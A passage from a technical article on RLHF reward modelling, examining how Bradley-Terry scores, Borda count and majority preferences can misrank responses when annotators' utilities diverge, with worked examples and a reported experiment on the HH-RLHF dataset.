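| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | about β/2 | about β/2 |

These rates apply when β is large. At β = 4.6, the exact formulas give a distortion of at most 2.34 for Nash learning, and at most 5.5 for standard RLHF if the chatbot is free to change completely.

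No method can do better than about β/2, because of the same flattening that hid the minority's losses in the two-type example. Suppose that β = 4.6 and that 19 percent of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 81 percent value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every win rate is then almost exactly 50 percent, so the special response can't be identified from the comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.19 and that of each other response is 0.08. With many responses to choose from, any method that uses one comparison per user will almost certainly miss it.

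The exponential figure for RLHF comes from a more elaborate construction with three responses. At β = 4.6, suppose 96.5 percent of users value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 3.5 percent value B at 1 and the rest at 0. Nearly all the comparisons are of A or B with C. B beats C slightly more often than A does (4.4 percent of the time against 4.3), so B gets a higher score than A. C has the highest score and the highest average utility, but the original model almost never produces it, and the limit on drift prevents the trained chatbot from producing it much more often. Training therefore moves the chatbot from A to B, whose average utility is about a sixth of A's. At β = 10, the same construction can reduce that fraction to about 1/640.

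Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion has no upper bound if the developer chooses the two responses in each pair in a correlated way rather than independently. They raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, which also fits a Bradley-Terry model and deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and the responses that the original model produces. In the three-response construction, C appears in nearly every comparison but almost never in the original model's output. Oko and colleagues study a version of RLHF that also clips the scores to a limited range. In a representative setting, its distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency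 in the comparisons and its frequency in the original model's output. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. A developer can therefore avoid the exponential loss by collecting comparisons on the original model's responses, but this doesn't remove the loss that comes from the comparisons themselves.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers average utility across the whole population but doesn't extend to groups within it. In the Pell Grant example, the guarantee would not protect low-income students as a group.

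### What a worst-case bound leaves out

Each of these bounds describes a worst-case population, and the group sizes in the examples above are finely tuned. If the minority were 3 percent of users instead of 3.5, A would beat C more often than B does, and RLHF would choose correctly. The bounds prove that large losses are possible, but they don't show how often real annotators divide this way or how much average utility a typical chatbot loses. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF "does not usually break down" just because users have diverse preferences, though that conclusion also comes from theory and depends on the mismatch in real training being moderate.

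Distortion is also a ratio, so its size depends on where zero is on the utility scale. In the example with the special response, the averages are 0.19 and 0.08, so the better response looks more than twice as good. Suppose that even the worst response is worth 1 to every user, perhaps because any answer is much better than none. Adding 1 to every utility doesn't change any choice, but the averages become 1.19 and 1.08, and the better response is only about 10 percent better.

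## The view that ranking by win rate is adequate or right

Gölz and colleagues calculate losses in average utility. A defender of standard practice can answer that a reward model only needs to order responses sensibly, whether or not the Bradley-Terry formula is true. They can also deny that average utility is the right standard. No single paper makes the whole case, and some of the arguments come from work on elections.

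### Getting the order right

In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes N responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Doubling every score, or squeezing the high ones closer together, doesn't change which response the program keeps. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model only needs to rank any two responses in the same order as their true utilities, a property called order consistency. It doesn't need to predict win rates accurately, which is what Bradley-Terry models are trained to do.

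This is enough for best-of-N sampling but not for training with a drift penalty, where the size of a lead matters. With a penalty of 0.1, the risky joke's lead of 0.41 made it 58 times as common as the pun. Half that lead would make it about 8 times as common.

Developers can't observe true utilities, so they can only check whether the reward model agrees with annotators. Sun and colleagues link this agreement to true utility by assuming that annotators choose the truly better response at least half the time, and more often when the gap in utility is wider. They prove that a reward model that almost always agrees with such annotators must usually rank responses correctly. But by their formula, guaranteeing the correct order for 90 percent of pairs requires agreement with at least 99.94 percent of the annotators' choices. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of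 the time, and at that rate no reward model could predict more than about 84 percent of a new contractor's choices. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this kind of annotation, though a reward model may do much better than the guaranteed minimum.

When annotators are divided, the bigger problem is that order consistency assumes there is one true order. In the Pell Grant example, 80 percent of users choose the response with the lower average utility, so if average utility determines the true order, the assumption about annotators is false. If majority preference determines it instead, there may be no true order, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

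Sun and colleagues also propose an alternative to Bradley-Terry. It labels every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, then trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and that one response. The score is the logarithm of the predicted odds. This lets developers use off-the-shelf classifiers, but the classifier still estimates how often a response wins its comparisons in the data. If the dataset pairs responses at random, that win rate is the response's Borda count, so a polarizing response ranks where it did under Bradley-Terry.

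More than 12,000 runs tested Bradley-Terry reward models against classifiers, using six language models and two public datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The number of comparisons ranged from 5,000 to 40,000, and the share of wrong labels from 5 to 38 percent. Each reward model was then used to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifiers did better overall and were more robust to wrong labels, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong. Comparing responses to different prompts also helped, especially when the responses to a single prompt were very similar.

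The experiments used an existing reward model, with random errors added, to simulate the annotators and also to grade the results. All the simulated annotators therefore had the same values. The experiments are good evidence that developers can do without the Bradley-Terry formula when people agree but make mistakes, but they don't test what happens when people disagree.

### The closest fit to the win rates

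Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the comparisons and don't assume that true scores exist. They prove that fitting finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the actual win rates. "Closest" refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure that also appears in the drift penalty. For a pair with a true win rate of p and a fitted win rate of q, it is

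p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between a pair's true and fitted win rates is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The fit minimises the average divergence over all pairs, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. An error of a given size increases the divergence less when annotators are closely divided than when they mostly agree. Fitting 57 percent to a true rate of 60 gives a divergence of 0.0018, while fitting 96 percent to a true rate of 99 gives 0.0166, about nine times as much.

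To check this, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of artificial win rates so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were about as close to that model's scores as those fitted to the unaltered data. But the predicted win rates were wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data.

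Bradley-Terry can fit the data exactly if the winning and losing responses are independent given the prompt, so that knowing which response won gives no clue about which one it beat. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share of the winners to its share of the losers. If it makes up 3 percent of the winners for a prompt and 1 percent of the losers, its score is log 3, or about 1.10. Developers can create such data by having one program write good responses and another write bad ones. If they make each winner by editing the loser, the two are not independent and Bradley-Terry may fit badly.

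These results don't involve utilities, so they hold whether or not the annotators' utility distributions cross. But fitting the win rates perfectly doesn't show that they are the right target.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) argues that win rate is the only standard that comparison data support. It sets two requirements for grading a chatbot. First, when the chatbot and its opponent each give a fixed response, a higher win rate must mean a higher grade. Second, the overall grade must weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. Only an average of win rates, or of some increasing function of them, meets both. Average reward does so if the Bradley-Terry formula holds, but not in general.

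The requirement about fixed responses excludes strength of feeling from the start, because it gives the Pell Grant information a low grade whenever 80 percent of users reject it, however strongly the others prefer it. The developer still has to choose the opponent and the increasing function, and where Bradley-Terry fails, different choices can favour different chatbots.

### Misranked on which scale?

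An advantage of win rates is that they don't depend on a utility scale. The two jokes showed that the order of a crossing pair's averages does depend on one, and comparisons don't supply it. The pun is better on average if an annotator who hates the risky joke loses more than 1.5 times as much utility as one who loves it gains, and we can't tell from the 60–40 vote whether that is true.

Asking annotators for ratings doesn't establish which response has the higher average utility. The economics paper *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) examines surveys that ask whether people are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. It shows that standard methods can't establish which of two groups is happier on average unless happiness varies by exactly the same amount in both. Otherwise a different scale can reverse the result. Of the nine prominent areas of happiness research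 it examines, none meets the conditions for a ranking that holds on every scale. By definition, annotators' utilities vary more for polarizing responses than for bland ones, so comparing the average ratings of the two has the same problem.

*How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) examines how much such reversals threaten happiness research. For a pair of responses, the threat depends on how extreme a scale must be to reverse their ranking. If 95 percent of annotators love the risky joke and 5 percent hate it, the pun is better on average only if each annotator who hates the joke loses more than 19 times what each one who loves it gains. The curves still cross, but few people would defend that scale for wedding jokes. By contrast, the reward model misranks the Pell Grant information if each low-income student gains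 more than four times what each of the others loses, which is easy to believe of advice about paying for college. The scale argument therefore defends a win-rate ranking only when plausible scales disagree about which response is better on average.

### Comparing strength of feeling between people

Saying that one student gains more than four times what another loses requires comparing utilities between people, and economists have long disputed whether this is possible. Maskin (2024) recounts in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that Lionel Robbins rejected numerical utilities in 1932 and that Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, followed him. An experimenter can test whether someone prefers A to B by offering both, but there is no similar test of how strongly they prefer it. Choices between gambles do yield numbers, but Maskin points out that these reflect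 attitudes to risk, which are not the same as strength of preference.

Others have held that social choice requires comparing welfare between people. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, grants that this is false on a narrow reading but argues that philosophers should accept a revised version.

Ranking by win rate still weighs one person's preferences against another's, at a rate fixed in advance. Borda count averages annotators' percentiles, so moving a response from the bottom of one person's list to the top counts exactly as much as doing so for anyone else. One can defend this equal weighting as fair, much as people defend giving every voter one vote, but that is a moral claim and doesn't follow from the data.

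Averaging utilities also has a moral drawback, because it gives the most influence to the annotators with the strongest feelings. If 1 percent of annotators valued a piece of propaganda at 100 and the other 99 percent disliked it by 1, its average utility would be slightly positive. Siththaranjan and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they warn about catering to extreme preferences.

### Borda count is not majority rule

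Win rates are harder to defend as democratic when there are three or more responses, because the Borda winner, which has the highest average win rate, may lose a majority vote to another response. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank colours. Three rank them blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red wins under Borda count, with seven pairwise votes to blue's six. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) describes earlier work which found that Bradley-Terry fits with unrestricted scores follow unanimous preferences but can rank one response above another that a majority prefers.

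If the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly, this conflict disappears. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that the highest-scoring response then beats every other by majority vote, and that RLHF and Nash learning both choose it. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite breaking such rules, and conclude that it does follow majorities under mild assumptions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the assumption as having one evaluator judge each comparison. That matches typical reward-model data, but one evaluator is a poor guide to a divided population's preferences. If 40 percent of annotators hate the risky joke, there is a 40 percent chance that the evaluator is one of them.

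Maskin defends Borda count because, unlike a majority vote between two options, it can reflect how strongly people prefer one to the other. If someone ranks C between A and B, their preference between A and B is probably stronger than if they ranked C above or below both. Maskin proves that this is true on average, provided that nothing distinguishes the options in advance. He also shows that Borda count is the only rule that can use this information while meeting several other conditions, most of them mild. In one of his examples, a 45 percent minority prevails under Borda count because the minority ranks a third option between the other two.

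The drawback is that the order of A and B then depends on which other responses are in the pool. Maskin's clue is useful when those responses are varied, but ten near-copies ranked between A and B are little more evidence about the gap than one is. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes work showing that a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss can make the ranking robust to near-copies, so developers may be able to fix this problem without giving up comparisons.

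*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that Borda count's tilt towards broadly acceptable options may be one reason, besides safety training, why some chatbots feel like "the safe average". That might suit a company with a very broad audience, but not someone who wants a memorable wedding speech.

### Exaggeration and tactical voting

In a majority vote between two responses, nobody gains by lying. If the developer averages ratings instead, annotators can gain by giving their favourite the highest mark and the other response the lowest. Maskin considers this a serious weakness of rules that use utilities directly, because it arises even with only two options. If everyone exaggerated this way about the two jokes, the risky joke would average 3.4 and the pun 2.6, and the ratings would contain no more information than the 60–40 vote.

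Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count can also be manipulated once there are three or more responses. Someone who likes the pun best and the risky joke second can help the pun by voting for the limerick over the risky joke. Maskin accepts that rules based on rankings have this flaw, but thinks misreporting is a much bigger problem for rules based on utilities.

The risk that annotators will exaggerate or vote tactically depends on who they are. A hired contractor who judges a series of unrelated pairs has little reason to do either. Members of the public have more reason if they are rating answers about politics, or chatbots in which they have a stake. The risk of exaggeration is therefore a weak argument against collecting ratings from contractors, but a stronger one against collecting them from the public.

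## When crossing reverses a ranking and when it does not

If average utility is the standard, a reward model can rank a pair correctly even when the utility distributions cross, and it can misrank a pair even when one response dominates the other. Whether it misranks a pair depends largely on whether the same annotator values both responses, and on which other responses and pairs the dataset contains.

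### Why dominance usually settles the order

Suppose A dominates B, and every comparison draws its two utilities independently, as if one random annotator supplied the first and another random annotator supplied the second. Take any opponent C. If A's utility comes out at u, A wins with a probability equal to the share of C's distribution below u, with ties counting half. This share is the height of C's cumulative curve, written F(u). Averaging over A's distribution gives

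P(A beats C) = average of F(u) over A's utilities.

F never falls as u rises, so it is an increasing rescaling of utility. The win rates of A and B over C are their average utilities on that scale. Since A dominates B, A's average is at least as high as B's on every increasing scale, so A does at least as well as B against every opponent.

The same argument covers comparisons between A and B. B would win half its comparisons with an independent copy of itself, so A wins at least half of its comparisons with B. A's Borda count is therefore at least as high as B's, and higher if their distributions differ. By Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem, A also gets the higher score. If dominance orders every pair in a set of responses, the reward model ranks the set by average utility.

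This proof does not use proportional hazards, so it also covers the earlier Thurstone example, where one response dominates another but their hazards are not proportional.

*Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and Generalized Stochastic Precedence* (De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino, 2013) explains how decision theorists use the same formula for a different purpose. An investor saving for a house of uncertain price might judge each investment by the chance that it will pay for the house. If payoff and price are independent, this is the same as maximising average utility, with the price's cumulative distribution function as the utility function. In preference data, the opponent's utility takes the place of the price, so the utility function changes with the opponent.

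Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a special case of the dominance result. They write each response's utility as its average plus noise, and assume that the noise is independent across responses and always has the same distribution. They show that the scores then rank responses by average utility, under a further technical condition that normal and uniform noise both meet. Because the noise distribution is the same for every response, a better response has the same curve as a worse one, shifted upwards, so it dominates, as in the Gumbel and Thurstone models.

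The guarantee also requires the developer to compare all pairs equally often. Suppose four responses have independent normal utilities with a standard deviation of 1. A averages 4.4, B averages 4, a mediocre response averages 2.2 and a poor one averages 0. The dataset compares A only with the mediocre response, the mediocre response with the poor one, and the poor one with B. These pairs form no loop, so Bradley-Terry reproduces every win rate exactly:

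- A beats the mediocre response 94.0 percent of the time, and the mediocre response beats the poor one equally often. Each step adds 2.75 to the score, which puts A 5.51 above the poor response (after rounding).
- B beats the poor response 99.8 percent of the time, which puts B 6.06 above it.

The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although A dominates B and would win 61 percent of direct comparisons. With normal utilities, the log odds grow faster than the gap in averages, so B's single large step raises its score more than A's two smaller steps raise A's, even though the two steps cover a greater total distance. The cycle test can't detect this error because the comparisons contain no loop.

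### Crossing curves and the pool of responses

Two normal distributions with different spreads always cross, because the wider one has more annotators at both extremes. But if the utilities are independent, crossing doesn't reverse the result of a direct comparison. The difference between the two utilities is also normal, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. The result is above one half whenever A has the higher average, whatever the spreads.

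The order of the scores is less reliable, because it also depends on the other responses. Suppose a polarizing response A has an average utility of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5, while a bland response B has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A beats B 50.8 percent of the time. Suppose also that there is a third response with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is either weak (an average of −1) or strong (an average of 2).

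| Third response | A beats it | B beats it | A's Borda count | B's Borda count | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 61.7% | 99.7% | 54.2% | 66.3% | B |
| Strong | 38.3% | 0.1% | 46.4% | 33.1% | A |

(As before, a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win.)

A has the higher average in both cases, so the reward model misranks the pair when the third response is weak and ranks it correctly when the third response is strong. The weak response's cumulative curve is almost a single step from 0 to 1 near −1, which favors B because nearly everyone values B above −1, while 38 percent of annotators value A below that level. The strong response's step is near 2, which favors A because about 38 percent of annotators value A above that level and almost nobody values B that highly.

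The averages of A and B are close in this example, but the reversal doesn't depend on that. With the weak third response, B would still outscore A if B's average were −0.5, one unit below A's.

Any crossing pair can be reversed in this way. If A and B cross, more annotators value A above one utility level than value B above it, and the opposite holds at another level. A response that everyone values at the first level loses to A more often than to B, so adding enough copies of it gives A the higher Borda count. Adding copies of a response that everyone values at the second level does the same for B. So when utilities are independent and the developer compares all pairs equally often, the other responses can make either A or B rank higher if and only if the two cross.

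This suggests that a polarizing response's rank depends on the quality of the other responses in the pool. If most of them are poor, as they might be from an early version of a chatbot, the reward model will tend to favour responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable. If most are excellent, it will tend to favour responses that some annotators love.

If utilities are independent and those of the whole pool are spread evenly across their range, Borda count ranks responses by average utility even where their cumulative curves cross. With independent utilities, a response's Borda count is its average utility after rescaling by the average cumulative curve of all responses in the pool. An even spread makes that average curve a straight line, so the rescaling doesn't change the order. Developers can't easily arrange such a pool because they don't observe utilities.

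### When one annotator values both responses

When one annotator judges both responses, the two utilities are seldom independent, and this dependence can reverse a ranking even when the utility distributions do not cross. Suppose three annotators value two responses as follows.

| Annotator | Utility of A | Utility of B | Difference | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1 | +2.5 | A |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | B |
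| 3 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | B |

A's utilities, in ascending order, are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, each half a point above B's matching utility. A therefore dominates B and has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. But B wins two of the three comparisons, and a reward model fitted to this pair scores A 0.69 below B. If the two utilities in each comparison were drawn independently, A would win in six of the nine possible combinations.

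The effect can be much stronger with more annotators. Suppose 100 annotators value B at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Each of the first 99 values A one point higher than B, and the last values A at 1. The two responses have identical utility distributions, but A wins 99 percent of comparisons. If every annotator then values B half a point higher, B dominates A but still loses 99 percent of comparisons. De Santis and colleagues use a continuous version of this construction to show that two identical distributions can produce any win rate. *Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables* (Ghosh and Nanda, 2021) gives a similar example in which the dominant quantity is almost never the larger one.

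Dependence between the two utilities doesn't always make a dominant response lose most of its direct comparisons. Statisticians describe dependence separately from the two utility distributions with a copula, which captures only how annotators' ranks are related, such as whether those who value A more than other annotators do also value B more than others do. De Santis and colleagues prove that, for any given copula, a dominant response wins at least as often as it would if both responses had the same distribution. In the example with 100 annotators, that minimum is only 1 percent for B. For the copula of a normal distribution, it is 50 percent however strong the correlation, the same as for independent utilities.

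Even then, the scores can be in the wrong order, because correlation also affects comparisons with other responses. Suppose A, B and C have normal utilities with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0. B is an edited version of C, so annotators who like one tend to like the other, and the two responses' utilities have a correlation of 0.9. A's utility is uncorrelated with both. A beats B 53 percent of the time and C 66 percent of the time. But B beats C 87 percent of the time, because most annotators notice that the edit is an improvement and little else separates the two. B therefore gets the higher score, with a Borda count of 61 percent to A's 56 percent, even though A dominates both other responses and the majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair.

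### Symmetric utilities

Aouad and colleagues give a condition under which the majority should always prefer the response with the higher average utility. The condition is that each response's utilities are symmetric about their average, so for every annotator who values a response 1 point above its average, another values it 1 point below.

The three annotators above show that this condition is too weak as stated. A's utilities are symmetric about 2.5 and B's are symmetric about 2, but the majority prefers B. Aouad and colleagues' proof requires the utilities to be jointly symmetric, which means every annotator must have a mirror image whose utilities for all responses differ from the averages by the same amounts in the opposite directions. Annotator 1 values A 1 point above its average and B 1 point below, but no annotator in the example values A 1 point below its average and B 1 point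 above.

In their model, annotators also sometimes choose the response they like less, which makes the example less extreme. With this noise, A wins 56 percent of comparisons at the utilities in the table. If all the utilities were three times as large, annotators would make fewer mistakes and A would win only 45 percent.

This problem doesn't affect their results for utilities that are weighted sums of features, because there they assume that the annotators' whole preference vectors are symmetric, which makes the utilities jointly symmetric. The normally distributed preferences that economists often use also meet this stronger condition. If utilities are independent across responses, symmetry for each response is enough.

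However, joint symmetry guarantees only that the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. The fitted scores can still be wrong, as Aouad and colleagues show with their accuracy and humour example. The two groups there differ from the average preferences by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the majority is right in every pair, yet the fitted model still rewards humour.

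### Skewed differences

For a single pair, we only need to know how much more each annotator values A than B. A has the higher average utility if the mean difference is above zero, whether or not the utilities are independent. A wins most comparisons if the median difference is above zero. A majority can therefore prefer the response with the lower average utility only if the mean and median differences have opposite signs.

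This usually happens because the differences are skewed, with many annotators slightly preferring one response and a few strongly preferring the other. The three annotators' differences of +2.5, −0.5 and −0.5 are skewed this way, as are those in the earlier example where 70 percent of users gained 1 unit and 30 percent lost 4.

Ghosh and Nanda illustrate the problem with a choice between a guaranteed 999 points and a gamble that gives a 60 percent chance of 1,000 points and otherwise nothing. The two cumulative curves cross. The gamble beats the guaranteed option 60 percent of the time, but only by 1 point, and it falls short by 999 points the rest of the time, so it averages only 600 points.

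They argue that the gamble is better in a game where the player with more points after one round wins, regardless of the margin, while the certain option is better in a game where players add up their points over many rounds. Giving similar responses to millions of people, as a chatbot does, is more like the second game, provided that it makes sense to add up those people's utilities.

The size of a reversal is limited by how much annotators differ. The mean and median of any distribution are at most one standard deviation apart. So if A's lead in average utility is larger than the standard deviation of the annotators' utility differences between A and B, the majority must prefer A too. For the three annotators, the lead is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so a reversal is possible. This bound doesn't put an absolute limit on the harm, because a minority with very strong preferences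 also increases the standard deviation.

Belzunce and Martínez-Riquelme (2026), in *A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications*, study a condition on utility differences that rules out this kind of reversal. For every amount t, the share of annotators who prefer A by more than t must be at least as large as the share who prefer B by more than t. A then has at least as high an average utility as B and wins at least as often. A dominant response meets this condition if the two utilities are independent. If the utilities are jointly normal, the response with the higher average meets it for any spreads and correlation, even though the curves cross when the spreads differ.

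Developers who ask annotators how strongly they prefer the chosen response can roughly check for crossing. To pass, A should have at least as many total wins as B and at least as many "much better" verdicts. This assumes that annotators mean roughly the same thing by "much better". The example with three annotators would fail because B has more supporters but A has the only strong one.

### Cycles and intransitive dice

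With three or more responses, crossing can also make majority preferences cyclic. For example, most annotators may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Steinhaus and Trybuła showed in 1959 that this can happen even when all the utilities are independent. *Intransitive Dice* (Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known examples, the dice that Bradley Efron invented and Martin Gardner made famous in 1970. Each die can stand for a response, with its six faces as six equally common utilities.

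| Die | Faces | Average | Beats, two thirds of the time | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.67 | B | 48.6% |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | C | 50% |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 | 3.33 | D | 51.4% |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | A | 50% |

A beats B and B beats C, even though each winner has the lower average. The dice also fail the cycle test badly. Yet if a developer compared all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores would rank the dice exactly by their averages, with C first, B and D tied, and A last. This is because the faces of the four dice together span 0 to 6, which makes the scale that Borda count uses nearly linear.

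If three responses with independent utilities form a cycle, every pair must cross. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If A dominated B, it would do at least as well as B against C, so it would beat C too, and there would be no cycle.

Independence also limits how strong a cycle can be. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020, *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*) report that the smallest win rate in a cycle can be at most 61.8 percent with three responses and 66.7 percent with four, so Efron's dice reach the limit for four. With more responses the limit rises towards 75 percent but never reaches it. Cycles can be stronger when the same annotators judge both responses. If three annotators rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, every win rate in the cycle is 66.7 percent, which is above the 61.8 percent limit under independence.

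A cycle doesn't necessarily mean the reward model is wrong. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand describe three dice with the faces 1, 5, 9; 2, 6, 7; and 3, 4, 8. Each die beats one of the others five times in nine, but all three average 5. Bradley-Terry gives them equal scores, which is correct judged by average utility.

Experiments with random dice suggest that cycles are most common when the averages are equal and no order would be a mistake. Conrey and colleagues examined every set of three different six-sided dice with faces from 1 to 6 and an average of 3.5. Of the 2,333 sets without ties, 577 (about 25 percent) formed a cycle. But when they drew 1,000 random sets of three 50-sided dice and let the averages vary, they found only three cycles.

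### What each condition guarantees

The table assumes that A has a higher average utility than B. The last column also assumes unlimited data, a separate score for each response, and the same number of comparisons for every pair.

| Condition | Does A win at least half its comparisons with B? | Does A score at least as high as B? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent utilities, and A dominates B | Yes | Yes |
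| Independent utilities, with the same noise distribution for every response | Yes | Yes |
| Independent utilities that, across the whole pool, lie evenly over their range | Not always | Yes |
| Independent normal utilities with different spreads | Yes | Not always |
| Jointly symmetric utilities, including jointly normal ones | Yes | Not always |
| For every amount t, at least as many annotators prefer A by more than t as prefer B by more than t | Yes | Not always |
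| A's lead in average utility is larger than the standard deviation of the annotators' differences | Yes | Not always |
| A dominates B, but the same annotator values both | Not always | Not always |
| Each response's utilities are symmetric separately, but the same annotator values both | Not always | Not always |

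## Experiments in which the annotators' values are known

Nobody can check an ordinary reward model against average utility, because nobody knows how much real annotators value each response. Some researchers therefore simulate annotators whose values they choose, generate comparisons from those values, fit scores in the usual way, and check whether the scores rank the responses by average utility.

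### Options worth double or nothing

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind, using numbers between 0 and 1 in place of responses. Every annotator values an option below 0.8 at its own number. For options from 0.8 upwards, the same half of the annotators always values the option at twice its number, and the other half always values it at 0. The option at 0.9, for example, is worth 1.8 to half the annotators and 0 to the rest, which averages 0.9. Each option's average utility therefore equals its number, so a correct ranking would run from 0 up to 1.

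Borda count gives a different ranking. Suppose each annotator compares the option at 0.9 with a random opponent:

- Annotators who get double prefer it to every steady option and to the gambles between 0.8 and 0.9, so it wins 90 percent of their comparisons.
- Annotators who get nothing prefer every steady option to it. They are indifferent between it and the other gambles, which make up 20 percent of the line, so with ties counting half it wins 10 percent.

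Its Borda count is the average of the two, 50 percent. For annotators in the first group, a steady option worth x beats a share x of the line. For those in the second group, it also beats all the gambles, which adds 20 percentage points. Averaging the two groups gives a Borda count of x + 0.1, which equals 50 percent when x is 0.4. So an option with an average utility of 0.9 ties with a steady option worth 0.4 and ranks below any worth more. By the same calculation, every gamble ties with a steady option worth between 0.35 and 0.45. About 16 percent of all possible pairs are in the wrong order.

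Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted scores that closely followed Borda count and departed from average utility. Their theorem predicts this result for unlimited data and unconstrained scores, and the experiment adds evidence that ordinary fitting gets close to that limit.

In this example, every gamble splits the annotators 50–50 against every steady option, whether the steady option is worth 0.1 or 0.7, so no majority outvotes anyone. A gamble ranks near the middle because it ties with almost everything, while a good steady option ranks higher because it beats the worse steady ones.

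As with the two jokes, whether the ranking is wrong depends on the utility scale, which the comparisons don't measure. If a winning gamble were worth its own number instead of double, every annotator would make the same choices, but the option at 0.9 would average 0.45, so ranking it level with a steady option worth 0.4 would be nearly right.

### Reward models that predict a spread

To detect options like these gambles, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed and tried two forms of distributional reward model, which predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score.

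The mean-and-variance model outputs two numbers for each response, the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Its predicted win rate is the earlier formula for independent normal utilities, and training minimises

loss = −log Φ((winner's mean − loser's mean) / √(winner's variance + loser's variance)).

The categorical model instead divides the utility scale into evenly spaced levels, ten in their main experiment, and outputs a probability for each level. To get a win rate, it compares every level of one response with every level of the other:

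loss = −log [P(winner's level is higher) + ½ P(the levels are equal)].

The categorical form suits polarizing responses better because it can put probability at both ends of the scale and none in the middle. A five-level version could represent the risky joke exactly, putting 60 percent at 5 and 40 percent at 1, and would predict its true win rate of 60 percent over the pun. A normal distribution with the joke's true mean (3.4) and standard deviation (1.96) would predict 58 percent and wrongly suggest that most annotators feel lukewarm about the joke.

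Like the proportional-hazards derivation, both forms assume that the two utilities in a comparison are independent.

A distributional model also gives a measure of how divided the annotators are across a whole dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt the explained-variance statistic from regression:

r² = variance of the responses' means / (that variance + average variance within a response).

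If annotators agreed about every response, r² would be 1. It is 0.34 when calculated from the true utilities in the double-or-nothing test, even though annotators disagree about only a fifth of the options. In that test, the distributional models correctly predicted wide distributions for the options above 0.8.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

The larger experiment in the same paper used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful and honest of two responses in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison isn't given the objective behind each choice. The experimenters know that objective, but they don't know any utilities.

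Combining the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons caused little conflict, because a reward model could infer the objective from the prompt. The harmlessness comparisons mostly came with prompts written by people to provoke bad behaviour, and the helpfulness comparisons with ordinary requests. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. As a check, they also had it label by the original objective, and it agreed with the human raters 63 percent of the time. The conflict in this experiment is partly artificial, and a developer who merged the original labels would probably see less of it.

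They then fine-tuned several reward models from Llama 2, an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters. They tested each on 187 pairs of responses to prompts meant to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety training. Each pair had one response from ChatGPT and one from Claude, one of them safe and the other harmful. They separately measured how often each reward model agreed with human raters about which of two responses to an ordinary request was more helpful.

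| Reward model | Training labels | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, using a low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
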